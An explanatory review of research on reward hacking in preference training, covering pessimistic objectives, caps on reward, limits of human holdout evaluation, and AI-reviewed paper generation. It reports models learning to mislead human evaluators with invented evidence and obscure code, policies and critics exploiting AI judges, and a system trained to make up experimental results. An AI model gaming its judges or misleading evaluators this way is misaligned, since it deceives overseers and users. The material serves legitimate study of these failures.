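A pessimistic objective scores a policy by the worst reward function that still fits the labels:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{r \in S}\; \left\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]\right\}$$

Here S is the set of reward functions that fit the data well. Subtracting the reference model's average matters because comparisons reveal only differences between scores.

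Suppose no labelled pair contains a certain unusual answer. Two reward functions can then fit the labels equally well but disagree about that answer. Both give a familiar answer a reward of 1, but one gives the unusual answer 3 and the other gives it −1. Ordinary training might select the first function and train the model to give the unusual answer. A pessimistic objective uses each answer's lowest reward, so it favours the familiar answer, at 1, over the unusual one, at −1.

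Taking the minimum score in an ensemble is similar, but it covers only the few reward models the developer has trained. Nobody can list every reward function that fits the data for a language model, so practical methods have to approximate the set.

### A steeper penalty on rare outputs

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, approximate pessimism by changing the penalty. In simplified form, let e(y) be the reward model's error on output y, and let ε be its root-mean-square size on the reference model's outputs. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then bounds the average error on the policy's outputs:

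$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e(y)| \le \varepsilon\sqrt{C}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The coefficient C measures how poorly the reference model's outputs cover the policy's. If the policy always writes something that the reference model writes once in 100 draws, C is 100 and the average error can be ten times ε. The KL divergence in this case is only 4.6 nats, so it is a poor indicator of the possible error. Chi-squared divergence equals (C − 1)/2, so penalising it limits the possible error directly.

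χPO replaces the logarithm of each probability ratio z in the DPO loss with z + log z, which corresponds to penalising chi-squared and KL divergence together. It also clips extreme values. If true scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty alone can make an output up to about 22,000 times as likely as it was before training. Adding the chi-squared penalty lowers that limit to roughly 11 times.

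In the example of the invented result, the double penalty at β = 0.1 lowers the probability of inventing from over 99.99% to 1.8%. The KL penalty alone would need a β of about 0.69 to do the same. At these settings, the two methods differ on ordinary choices. Suppose the reference model writes each of two honest answers half the time, and one deserves a reward one point higher than the other. The policy writes the better answer 81% of the time with the KL penalty alone and 99.97% of the time with both penalties. The double penalty mainly restricts rare outputs and has little effect on the choice among common ones.

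Huang and colleagues prove that, with a well-chosen β and n labelled pairs, the χPO policy's true reward falls short of any other policy's by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where C belongs to that other policy. So it does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. The proof assumes that:

- labellers' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model;
- both outputs in every pair come from the reference model;
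- the set of policies the model can represent includes the best policy under the double penalty;
- the policy's implied scores stay within a fixed range.

The constant in front of the bound grows exponentially with the range of true scores. For a range of five points, it includes a factor of about 22,000, so the bound is useful for showing how error shrinks with more data, but not for predicting how large the error will be. There is also a proof that no method can have such a guarantee if people's preferences don't fit a single score, as when the preferences form a cycle.

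DPO lacks χPO's protection against errors in the reward model. In one example, the reference model writes a safe answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It very rarely writes two other answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. If both are missing from the labelled pairs, the reward model can easily confuse them. At a small β, DPO then gives the worthless answer far too much probability, and at a large β it barely improves on the reference model. With a suitable β, χPO stays close to the value of the safe answer.

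Huang and colleagues tested χPO by training a model with one billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4o judging the summaries against a baseline:

| β | Passes over the data | DPO win rate (%) | χPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 | 56.5 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3 | 56.1 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 | 48.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 | 50.6 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4 | 52.8 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 | 51.6 |

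χPO made poor settings much less harmful but did not clearly improve on a well-tuned DPO. With a β ten times too small, DPO collapsed, while χPO lost only a few points. At the standard setting in the first row, the difference between them is well within the margin of error.

### When labels are wrong by luck

Developers often train on preference data from other models, which breaks χPO's assumption about where the pairs come from. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2025) studies this case and describes two ways a few unlucky labels can make a policy worse. In Type I reward hacking, a poor answer that appears in few comparisons happens to win, and the policy learns to produce it. In Type II, a good answer that appears in few comparisons happens to lose, and the policy gets worse at something the starting model did well.

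Reward hacking can occur even in small examples with three possible answers and true rewards between 0 and 1. For a dataset of any size, there is such an example where DPO and SimPO have about a one-in-ten chance or more of adopting a poor answer and losing over 0.15 of true reward, whatever the value of β. χPO fails in the same way when β is at most 1/3. In other examples, these methods make a starting model worse when it was already the best available. This can happen even if the policy moves only a short way from the starting model, because one wrong label on a rare answer is enough.

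Their remedy for Type I, called POWER, trains the policy against an adversary that looks for a reward function that fits the labels but gives the policy a low score. In place of the KL penalty, it uses a weighted entropy term that favours spreading probability over many answers. With weights of one over the answer's length, the method reduces to maximising

$$\log \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\beta\left[\frac{\log \pi(w)}{|w|} - \frac{\log \pi(l)}{|l|} + \frac{1}{|w|} - \frac{1}{|l|}\right]\right) + \eta\beta\,\frac{\log \pi(w)}{|w|}$$

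for a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, where |w| and |l| are their lengths in tokens. The first part resembles SimPO with a margin that depends on length. The second part rewards the policy for keeping the preferred answer likely, and η sets its strength. POWER's guarantee resembles χPO's, but the pairs can come from any model. It still assumes Bradley-Terry choices, bounded scores and a set of reward functions that contains the true one.

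POWER doesn't prevent Type II, so Rashidinejad and Tian add dynamic labels. Each label l starts at 1, meaning that the recorded winner won, and changes during training:

$$l_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,l_t + \gamma\,\bar l_t$$

Here l̄ is the label at which the policy's preference between the two answers would stop changing. The policy learns quickly from pairs that appear often, before their labels have moved far. The labels of rare pairs reach l̄ first, so the policy stays close to where it started on those pairs. The proof relies on counting how often each pair appears, but in real preference data most pairs appear only once, so the method's success there must depend on similar pairs having similar effects on the policy.

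Rashidinejad and Tian compared POWER with more than a dozen other methods on Llama-3-8B models. Some of their results appear below as length-adjusted win rates (%) against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2. HelpSteer2 provided about 7,000 preference pairs and UltraFeedback about 61,000.

| Method | HelpSteer2, existing pairs | HelpSteer2, own outputs | UltraFeedback, existing pairs | UltraFeedback, own outputs |
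|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.0 | 33.4 | 4.8 | 33.4 |
| DPO | 18.5 | 40.9 | 22.5 | 44.2 |
| DPO with likelihood loss | 18.3 | 39.9 | 19.1 | 46.0 |
| χPO | 11.1 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 44.3 |
| SimPO | 25.4 | 43.2 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| POWER | 29.6 | 43.5 | 23.7 | 46.9 |
| POWER with dynamic labels | 31.5 | 47.2 | 27.0 | 49.0 |

χPO did at least as well as DPO when the pairs came from the starting model's own outputs, and much worse when they came from an existing dataset. That is what its assumptions would lead one to expect, though the starting models also differed between these settings. POWER with dynamic labels came first in all four columns.

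Part of this gain could come from answers that AlpacaEval's judge model scores too highly, but results on tasks with checkable answers are somewhat reassuring. On a set of school mathematics problems, models trained using POWER with dynamic labels scored the same as the starting model or up to seven points higher, while those trained with SimPO sometimes scored much lower.

### Keeping good examples likely

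DPO can make the preferred answer less likely while increasing its probability relative to the rejected answer. Suppose the probability of the preferred answer falls from 1% to 0.1%, and that of the rejected answer from 1% to 0.001%. The DPO loss falls because the preferred answer is now 100 times as likely as the rejected one. But the policy generates the preferred answer only a tenth as often as before, and the lost probability has moved to other answers.

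*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in a simple model that ignores word order, DPO can move probability towards strings that repeat whichever word most distinguishes the preferred answer from the rejected one. The preferred answer loses probability fastest when the two answers are similar, as two drafts of the same research plan might be.

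Length penalties don't solve the more general problem of overoptimisation. When Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues added one to DPO, the policy still overoptimised, possibly more than before.

The usual fix is to add a likelihood loss, −α log π(w), which grows as the preferred answer becomes less probable. In the example above it rises by 2.3α, so with a large enough α the change no longer lowers the total loss. Earlier proofs that this prevents overoptimisation require a convexity condition that language models don't meet, and Huang and colleagues show that the fix can fail without it. Adding the loss lowered DPO's win rate in three of the four settings in the table above. POWER includes a length-adjusted version of the same loss and did much better, so the rest of its objective evidently matters too.

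A likelihood loss also keeps the dataset's preferred answers likely, whatever their quality. If reviewers preferred a plan because it was confidently written, the loss keeps similar plans likely.

### Copying a family of reward models

Fisch and colleagues trace DPO's problem to labels that look more certain than they are. When each pair has only one label, the preferred answer appears to win every time. The loss then keeps falling as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero. A larger β slows this down, but training still pushes that probability towards zero at any value of β.

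Their alternative, reward model distillation, first fits an ordinary reward model and then trains the policy to reproduce its score differences. For two answers y₁ and y₂, the loss is

$$\left(r(y_1) - r(y_2) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}{\pi(y_2)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}\right)^2$$

If the reward model scores two answers 1.5 points apart, the loss is lowest when the policy's implied scores are also 1.5 points apart, and it rises again if the gap widens further. With data that cover every possible answer, minimising this loss gives the same policy as the KL-penalised objective.

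That policy still inherits the reward model's mistakes. The pessimistic version therefore uses a family of reward models and maximises the policy's gain over the reference model under the worst of them, minus a KL penalty. Fisch and colleagues prove that the solution is always the best policy for one member of the family, and that it is the closest of these policies to the reference model. Closeness here is measured by KL divergence in the opposite direction from the penalty, which heavily penalises a policy for giving low probability to answers that the reference model often writes. The strength of the guarantee depends on which reward models the family contains. A small family may contain none close to the truth, and a very large one will contain, for any change from the reference model, a member that scores the change as worse.

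The experiment used summaries with an artificial length bias. A reward model trained on the original preference data provided the gold score and relabelled all the pairs. From these, 30,000 pairs were chosen so that the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. For DPO and its variants, β was chosen on validation data from seven values between 0.01 and 100, which makes this comparison fairer than most.

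When longer summaries were preferred at most half the time, every version with distillation beat DPO, and a family of five reward models generally did best. A single reward model did best when longer summaries were preferred more than 60% of the time. The gold model tended to favour longer summaries, so the first case was harder.

Fisch and colleagues built the family using knowledge that a developer won't usually have. They knew the bias was length, and trained the five reward models on subsets with different degrees of it. A family made of versions of one reward model saved at different points in training brought no gain. On a dataset of helpful replies without an artificial bias, the policy trained with the family beat the starting model in 65.8% of comparisons, and the DPO policy beat it in 64.2%.

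### Putting a ceiling on the reward

A simpler kind of caution leaves the reward model alone and limits how much reward a high score can earn. The method of Fu and colleagues, Preference As Reward (PAR), compares an output's score r with the scores of M reference outputs for the same prompt:

$$r_{\mathrm{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{sigmoid}(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}}^{m})$$

This reward is the chance, predicted by the Bradley-Terry formula, that a judge would prefer the output to a reference output. If the reference output scores 2, raising the policy's score from 2 to 4 increases the reward from 0.50 to 0.88. Raising it from 6 to 8 adds less than 0.02, so the policy has little to gain from the extreme scores where the reward model is least reliable. One reference output per prompt worked about as well as ten.

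The ceiling addresses a pattern seen in ordinary PPO training, where Fu and colleagues found that a two-billion-parameter policy began reward hacking when the proxy score reached about 6. That threshold applies only to their reward model's scale. Predicted preference is a more portable measure. It matched the judge's win rates up to about 0.8, after which win rates fell.

The table compares PAR with other defences by their length-adjusted win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. It gives results after one full pass over the data and at each method's best saved version. Minmax rescales scores by the lowest and highest seen so far, and log-sigmoid shaping takes the logarithm of a sigmoid similar to PAR's.

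| Method | After one pass (%) | Best version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.1 | 70.5 |
| ODIN | 0.0 | 69.0 |
| WARM | 60.7 | 70.0 |
| Log-sigmoid shaping | 47.6 | 72.2 |
| Minmax | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| PAR | 70.8 | 69.4 |

After one pass, PAR was far ahead of ordinary PPO, but all the methods were about equal at their best. PAR's best version on the test set scored slightly below its final one, which gives an idea of how noisy the scores are. PAR's benefit is a longer period in which training can safely be stopped. It held up through a second pass, while Minmax and WARM declined. ODIN, which shortened answers in Beigi and colleagues' tests, collapsed here and produced the longest answers.

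Fu and colleagues saw no reward hacking when they replaced PPO with GRPO, and they suggest that GRPO is more stable because it doesn't learn an estimate of the expected score. But GRPO doesn't always prevent reward hacking. Liu, Yu and colleagues saw severe reward hacking when they used it with judges that gave a score without reasoning first.

### What caution costs

A penalty on drift suppresses good discoveries as well as exploits. If the rare answer in the first example truly deserved its reward of 3, a β of 0.5 would still limit its probability to 5.2%. Steeper penalties suppress discoveries more strongly. Suppose the reference model writes a certain kind of research plan once in a million attempts. Always writing plans of that kind requires at least 13.8 nats of KL divergence, which gives a penalty of 1.4 reward points at β = 0.1. The chi-squared penalty for the same change would be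 about 50,000 points, so the policy would never make it.

Some of this loss is unavoidable. In Huang and colleagues' example with two rare answers, no method can reliably find the better one if the labels include neither. A developer who wants the policy to produce such answers needs new judgements of them, which a different penalty won't supply.

The strength of the penalty, β, is also hard to set, because the right value can't be worked out from the training data. Huang and colleagues prove that an ideal β exists for χPO but know no way to compute it from the data. Their default value has a weaker guarantee, with an error bound that grows with C instead of its square root. In Fisch and colleagues' experiments, the best β for the DPO-based methods fell as the data favoured longer answers more strongly.

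Best-of-n needs the same kind of tuning. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of responses that look unfamiliar. It measures unfamiliarity by how badly a small network predicts the output of a second, fixed network built on the reward model's features. A weight λ sets the balance, from 0 for the reward model alone to 1 for familiarity alone. Weights between about 0.6 and 0.8 beat both extremes for most values of n. The method also resisted reward hacking better than sampling with a chi-squared penalty.

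Finding such a range requires a measure of quality that the policy isn't optimising. A developer with such a measure can also use it to stop ordinary training at its best point, which matched PAR in Fu and colleagues' comparison. Without that measure, a cautious default still limits the damage from training too long, but the developer can't tell how much real improvement it has prevented.

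## What can held-out human judgements catch, and what do they miss?

Held-out human judgements can show that a rising proxy score no longer reflects what people think of a policy's outputs. They miss errors that the judges don't notice, and they become less reliable each time a developer acts on them. A judgement counts as held out only while nobody has used it to train or select the policy, so a developer has to decide in advance what each batch is for.

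### Measuring, stopping and retraining

The simplest way to use held-out human judgements is to evaluate the finished policy once, for example by asking people to compare its answers with the starting model's. A developer can also collect judgements during training and stop when they become less favourable, or add them to the preference data and retrain the reward model.

Stopping uses the judgements up gradually. The developer keeps the checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) with the best result, and part of that result is luck. Suppose training achieved nothing, so that every checkpoint truly wins 50% of comparisons with the starting model. If each checkpoint gets its own independent comparisons, the best one will on average appear to have these win rates:

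| Checkpoints judged | 100 comparisons each | 780 comparisons each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| 20 | 59.3% | 53.3% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 54.5% |

Neighbouring checkpoints produce similar outputs, so the inflation is usually smaller in practice. Choosing the top checkpoint may still be sensible, but the developer needs new comparisons to measure how good it is.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of anonymous answers, before releasing Llama 4. The site's policy let some companies publish only their best result, which can inflate scores. LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that 50 such tests with 3,000 votes add only about 11 Elo points, and that the advantage fades as new votes arrive. Eleven points correspond to a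 win rate of 51.6%, so the inflation is small with that many votes. But an expert panel rarely supplies thousands of votes or a steady stream of new ones. Small errors also matter when the candidates are close. In simulations based on a public leaderboard, *The Leaderboard Lottery* found that the top-ranked model was truly the best at most 58% of the time.

Retraining on held-out judgements ends their use as an independent check, because the policy then optimises a score fitted to them. It also makes later votes from the same people less informative. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark drawn from the same kind of prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They interpret such gains as a sign that the model fits the Arena better, more than that it has improved in general. New votes from Arena users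 couldn't settle whether they are right, because a model that had only learned those users' tastes would win those votes too.

### Can a holdout set be reused?

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that reusing a holdout set can greatly inflate the accuracy measured on it. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. They kept the attributes that happened to correlate with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest correlations. It scored over 63% on the holdout set.

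Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout set:

1. The analyst proposes something to measure, such as a classifier's accuracy, and the program computes it on both the training set and the holdout set.
2. If the two results differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, the program returns the training result. The analyst learns only that the two are close.
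3. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout result with some random noise and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of overfitted results grows more slowly than the square of that size. On the random data, it prevented the false accuracy of 63%.

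The proof allows the first estimate to come from any source, so a developer could replace the training result with the win rate that the reward model predicts. But by the proof's formula, guaranteeing answers to 100 questions to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence and a budget of one, takes about 1.4 million holdout examples. Dwork and colleagues didn't intend those constants for practical use, and far looser settings worked in their experiment.

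Thresholdout is also poorly suited to human judgement. It protects the prompts from overuse, but it doesn't save labour, because people have to judge each checkpoint's new outputs. Once reward hacking starts, the reward model and the people disagree at nearly every checkpoint, which soon exhausts Thresholdout's budget for disagreements. Its guarantee covers only errors due to chance, so if most raters overvalue confident writing, its estimates will include that bias.

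### How many comparisons are enough?

Suppose the policy truly wins a fraction p of comparisons, and the developer wants to distinguish this from 50%. Allowing a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), the number of independent comparisons needed is about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

Distinguishing a true win rate of 55% from 50% takes about 780 comparisons, or (0.98 + 0.42)² / 0.0025, for a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. A win rate of 60% takes only about 190, but 52% takes 4,900. Judging 20 checkpoints with 780 comparisons each requires 15,600 judgements, so people can rarely locate the peak of a training run precisely.

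If an expert needs half an hour to compare two research plans, 780 comparisons take 390 hours. A developer who can collect only 100 comparisons has an 80% chance of detecting an improvement if the true win rate is about 64%. They would often miss a smaller improvement or an equally small decline.

The comparisons also have to be independent. Ten people judging the same pair of outputs don't provide ten independent pieces of evidence about the policy, because their verdicts all depend on how it did on that one prompt. If verdicts on the same pair have a correlation of 0.2, then 780 verdicts on 78 pairs carry about as much information as 280 independent ones, by the formula Kohli used for judges. A developer with a fixed budget therefore usually learns more from new prompts than from extra verdicts on old ones.

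Evaluators should decide how to count ties before they see the results. If a policy wins 40% of comparisons, loses 30% and ties 30%, counting each tie as half a win gives a win rate of 55%. Dropping the ties gives 57%, based on fewer comparisons.

### Blinding, order and agreement

Raters who know which output came from the new policy may favour it, particularly if they helped to build it. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used blinded ratings to check an AI judge. Its three authors rated 150 responses for harmfulness without seeing the model, the training step or the judge's score. They still knew the hypothesis, which raters from outside the project wouldn't have known.

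The order in which raters see the answers can also bias the result. Suppose raters automatically pick the first answer 10% of the time and otherwise judge fairly. If the new policy is no better than the old one but its answer always comes first, it will win 55% of comparisons, a difference just large enough for 780 comparisons to detect. Random ordering removes this bias but slightly dilutes real differences, so a true win rate of 55% becomes 54.5%.

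Agreement between raters indicates how noisy their verdicts are, but the raw percentage can mislead because raters can agree by chance. Two reviewers who each reject 90% of papers at random will agree 82% of the time. Measures such as Krippendorff's alpha and Cohen's kappa correct for this by scoring chance agreement as 0 and perfect agreement as 1. In the harmfulness ratings, alpha was 0.807 between a human rater and the other two, and 0.786 between the AI judge and pairs of human raters. Raters who agree may still share a mistake, as members of an ensemble may.

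### How a policy can mislead people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes such shared mistakes more common. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks with known answers. One model answered two-choice questions about long stories and argued for its choice. Its reward came from either a reward model specific to the task or a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The other model wrote programs and was rewarded when a program passed the two easiest tests.

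People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the stories, 35 freelance evaluators had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before training (%) | Wrong outputs approved after training (%) |
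|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Training hardly made the outputs more correct. The story model got better at inventing evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong answer. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote but failed the full set. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they were not being lazy.

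How far this applies to ordinary training is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported serious flaws they found by examining the original study's code. Training cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models were not given the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues gave the full stories to both the policy and reward models and switched to a newer policy model, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared.

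The critics did not repeat the human study, the runs with the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment, where the code had cut off about a third of the prompts. Their objection is a strong reason not to treat the increases in the table as typical of RLHF, but it doesn't undermine the finding that the evaluators approved more wrong answers. The policy was rewarded by a judge that couldn't check its claims, and it learned to mislead people who had three minutes to check them.

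### Do experts, time and AI assistance help?

Wen and colleagues didn't vary their evaluators' skill or time, so their experiment can't show how much more of either would help. The datasets offer some clues. Three to five readers with no time limit had settled the right answers to the story questions. The programming problems came with an average of 34 tests, whereas evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple ones per program. More time should therefore help when evaluators can get the evidence they need, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy, because untimed evaluators still missed errors in model-written summaries.

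Expert panels are also hard to reassemble. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of decisions facing European executives, concludes that human evaluation is the best way to assess open-ended work like this. But it acknowledges that another panel would produce different numbers, and that adding newer models becomes impractical once the original experts are unavailable. A developer who wants to compare this year's policy with last year's may have to pay a new panel to evaluate both.

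Another approach is to give the judge an AI critic. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems in two roles. The generator wrote a solution, and the critic argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker Gemini model judged each exchange eight times. If six verdicts favoured the generator, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

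Without a critic, the policy soon learned to exploit the judge, and its accuracy fell after peaking at 72.6%. Adding a critic raised the peak to 74.7%, and accuracy stayed near that level for many more steps. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more useful than the higher peak because it makes the choice of when to stop training matter less.

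The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs with no limit on length, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for a careful explanation. Kenton and colleagues report that critics in a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues learned to win with spurious objections.

The judge in these experiments was a model, and the evidence from human judges is mixed. Kenton and colleagues write that debate did not significantly improve human judges' accuracy in early experiments, while a 2023 study found that debate helped when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did. An AI critic might point a reviewer to a missing control experiment, but it might also talk the reviewer out of a correct verdict.

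### A worked design with separate topics

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to test whether an apparent gain extends beyond the data used to find it. The agent searches a fixed collection of news articles and writes reports with citations. The researchers improved its written instructions instead of its weights. An optimiser, also a language model, read records of the agent's work and AI judges' comments, then proposed new instructions. A report scored zero if its answer was wrong. Otherwise its score, up to 1, depended mostly on whether its sources existed, were relevant and supported its claims.

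The design has several safeguards:

- They divided the tasks by source article, so that no topic appeared in more than one set. The optimiser learned from 24 tasks and selected the best instructions on another 24, leaving 500 tasks on 254 topics for the final test.
- They repeated the whole search with three random seeds.
- They tested the chosen instructions on the original training questions to see whether memorised answers explained the gain.
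- They varied the feedback that the optimiser received.

| Seed | Gain on the 24 selection tasks | Gain on the 500 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| 1 | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| 2 | 0.147 | 0.112 |

The gains were real but smaller than they first appeared. With seed 0, reporting the selection score would have overstated the improvement by a factor of about 2.6.

Lumer and colleagues attribute this result to selection on a small, noisy sample rather than to memorisation. Almost half of that run's winning instructions consisted of training questions and their answers, but the gain on those exact questions was only 0.090, about the same as on new topics. The change in score varied between tasks with a standard deviation of about 0.32, so an average over 24 tasks has a standard error of 0.065. Picking the best of six equally good revisions could then add about 0.08 by luck, which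 supports their explanation.

General habits, such as attaching one citation to each claim and checking that the cited page supports it, carried over to new topics. The optimiser found them only when the judges reported each aspect of quality separately. The average gain on new topics was 0.075 with this detailed feedback and −0.021 with a single overall score, though each figure comes from just two runs. Instructions with the memorised answers removed achieved 57% of the full gain in a test on 100 tasks, too few to rule out chance.

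This protocol holds out topics, but the same AI judges score both the search and the final test. It can expose memorised answers and lucky selection, but not an error that the judges make on every topic. To look for such errors, one author labelled 48 pairs of claims and citations without seeing the judges' verdicts. The judge of factual support agreed with these labels 80% of the time (kappa 0.60). The judge of relevance agreed 78% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.23 because chance would have produced about 71% agreement. Claude Opus 4.8, from a different developer than the original judges, also confirmed the improvement, but on only 12 tasks. No people compared whole reports from before and after the search.

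### People or a stronger model?

A stronger model costs much less than a panel of experts and can grade thousands of outputs at every checkpoint, as the gold judges did in the experiments on rubrics. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that GPT-4 agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. It also cites a test in which GPT-4, grading on a ten-point scale, could reliably tell apart only three levels of quality.

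The bigger risk is a shared weakness, as with the synthetic gold scores. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), eight AI judges rejected an average of 42% of wrong answers shown alone, but only 30% when the answers came with the reasoning of the model that wrote them. They also rejected fewer correct answers, so the explanations made them more lenient overall. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, rejected more wrong answers when it saw the reasoning. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes ten cases in which an AI agent committed to an action too early. Two AI judges passed all ten, while the benchmark's scoring program failed them all. A larger judge of the same class did little better overall, but a top reasoning model did better.

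A frontier model may have no stronger model to judge it. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge weaker than the model it assesses can misrank models. Suppose both answer yes-or-no questions, and the new model is right whenever the judge is right and sometimes when the judge is wrong. Each extra correct answer contradicts the judge and is marked wrong, so among several such models, the best gets the lowest score. Even a judge that agrees with experts 85% of the time can misstate a model's average score by up to 15 points in either direction, so in the worst case it can reverse the order of two models almost 30 points apart.

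A developer can correct this bias with a small number of human verdicts. The judge scores a large set of outputs, people score a random sample of n outputs, and the average difference on that sample corrects the judge's overall average:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{judge's average} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\text{human}_i - \text{judge}_i)$$

Combining human verdicts with unlimited judge scores, using the best weighting, reduces the number of human verdicts needed to a fraction 1 − ρ² of the original, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and people's. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for verdicts of right or wrong, ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses. Such a judge could reduce the 780 human comparisons to 390 at best. In their experiments, reductions of more than half were rare and occurred only when leading models judged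 much weaker ones.

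## Do papers written to please an AI reviewer satisfy human experts?

Papers that please an AI reviewer seem to satisfy human experts much less than the reviewer's scores suggest. The clearest example is CycleResearcher, which learned to write papers by raising an AI reviewer's score. That reviewer rated the system's selected papers above accepted conference papers, but human experts rated them well below that level. The human test was small and used a different baseline, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

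### How CycleResearcher works

In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained one language model to write machine learning papers and another, CycleReviewer, to review them. They trained CycleReviewer on the reviews of 4,189 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference. For each new paper, CycleReviewer writes several reviews, from the harshest to the most generous, each with an overall score from 1 to 10. The proxy score is the average of these scores.

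The policy first learned to imitate about 12,700 accepted papers. It then went through rounds of preference optimisation:

1. The policy reads the reference list of a recent paper and writes three papers of its own.
2. CycleReviewer scores the three papers.
3. The paper with the highest score becomes the preferred output, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected output.
4. SimPO trains the policy on these pairs, while a likelihood loss keeps the preferred papers probable.
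5. The updated policy writes the papers for the next round.

To speed up training, Weng and colleagues required the policy to make up all the experimental results in these papers, as they state openly. The reward therefore couldn't depend on whether a proposed method works, only on things like how convincing the reported results looked, and no real data limited how convincing the policy could make them.

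Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the policy could learn superficial habits that CycleReviewer overrates, because CycleReviewer isn't updated while the policy trains. They plan to update the two together, which would probably require new human reviews of the policy's papers, since CycleReviewer's scores alone can't be used to identify its mistakes.

They also tested what each part of the training contributed, using the 12-billion-parameter version of the policy:

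| Version | Simulated score | Simulated acceptance rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.12 | 29.8 |
| Without repeated rounds | 5.21 | 32.9 |
| Full method | 5.36 | 35.1 |
| Without the likelihood loss | 4.91 | 12.0 |

Without the likelihood loss, preference optimisation made the policy worse, and its papers contained repetitive text and serious errors. CycleReviewer gave these papers low scores, so it can at least detect this kind of breakdown. But CycleReviewer also supplied the training signal and every score in the table. The comparison therefore shows that the likelihood loss stabilised training, but it doesn't show that experts would prefer the resulting papers.

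### Simulated scores and expert scores

CycleResearcher's highest scores came mostly from selection. Preference optimisation added only 0.24 points to the average simulated score, while writing 100 papers and keeping the best raised it from 5.36 to 7.02. Selection also raised the average score from the harshest simulated reviewer from 3.52 to 6.01.

Three experts in language processing then each rated ten of the winners and ten papers by AI Scientist, an earlier system that runs real experiments and writes them up. The experts followed ICLR's guidelines and read anonymised text.

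| Papers | CycleReviewer's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 | 7.02 | 4.8 |
| Accepted conference papers | 5.69 | 6.44 |
| AI Scientist | 4.31 | 3.6 |

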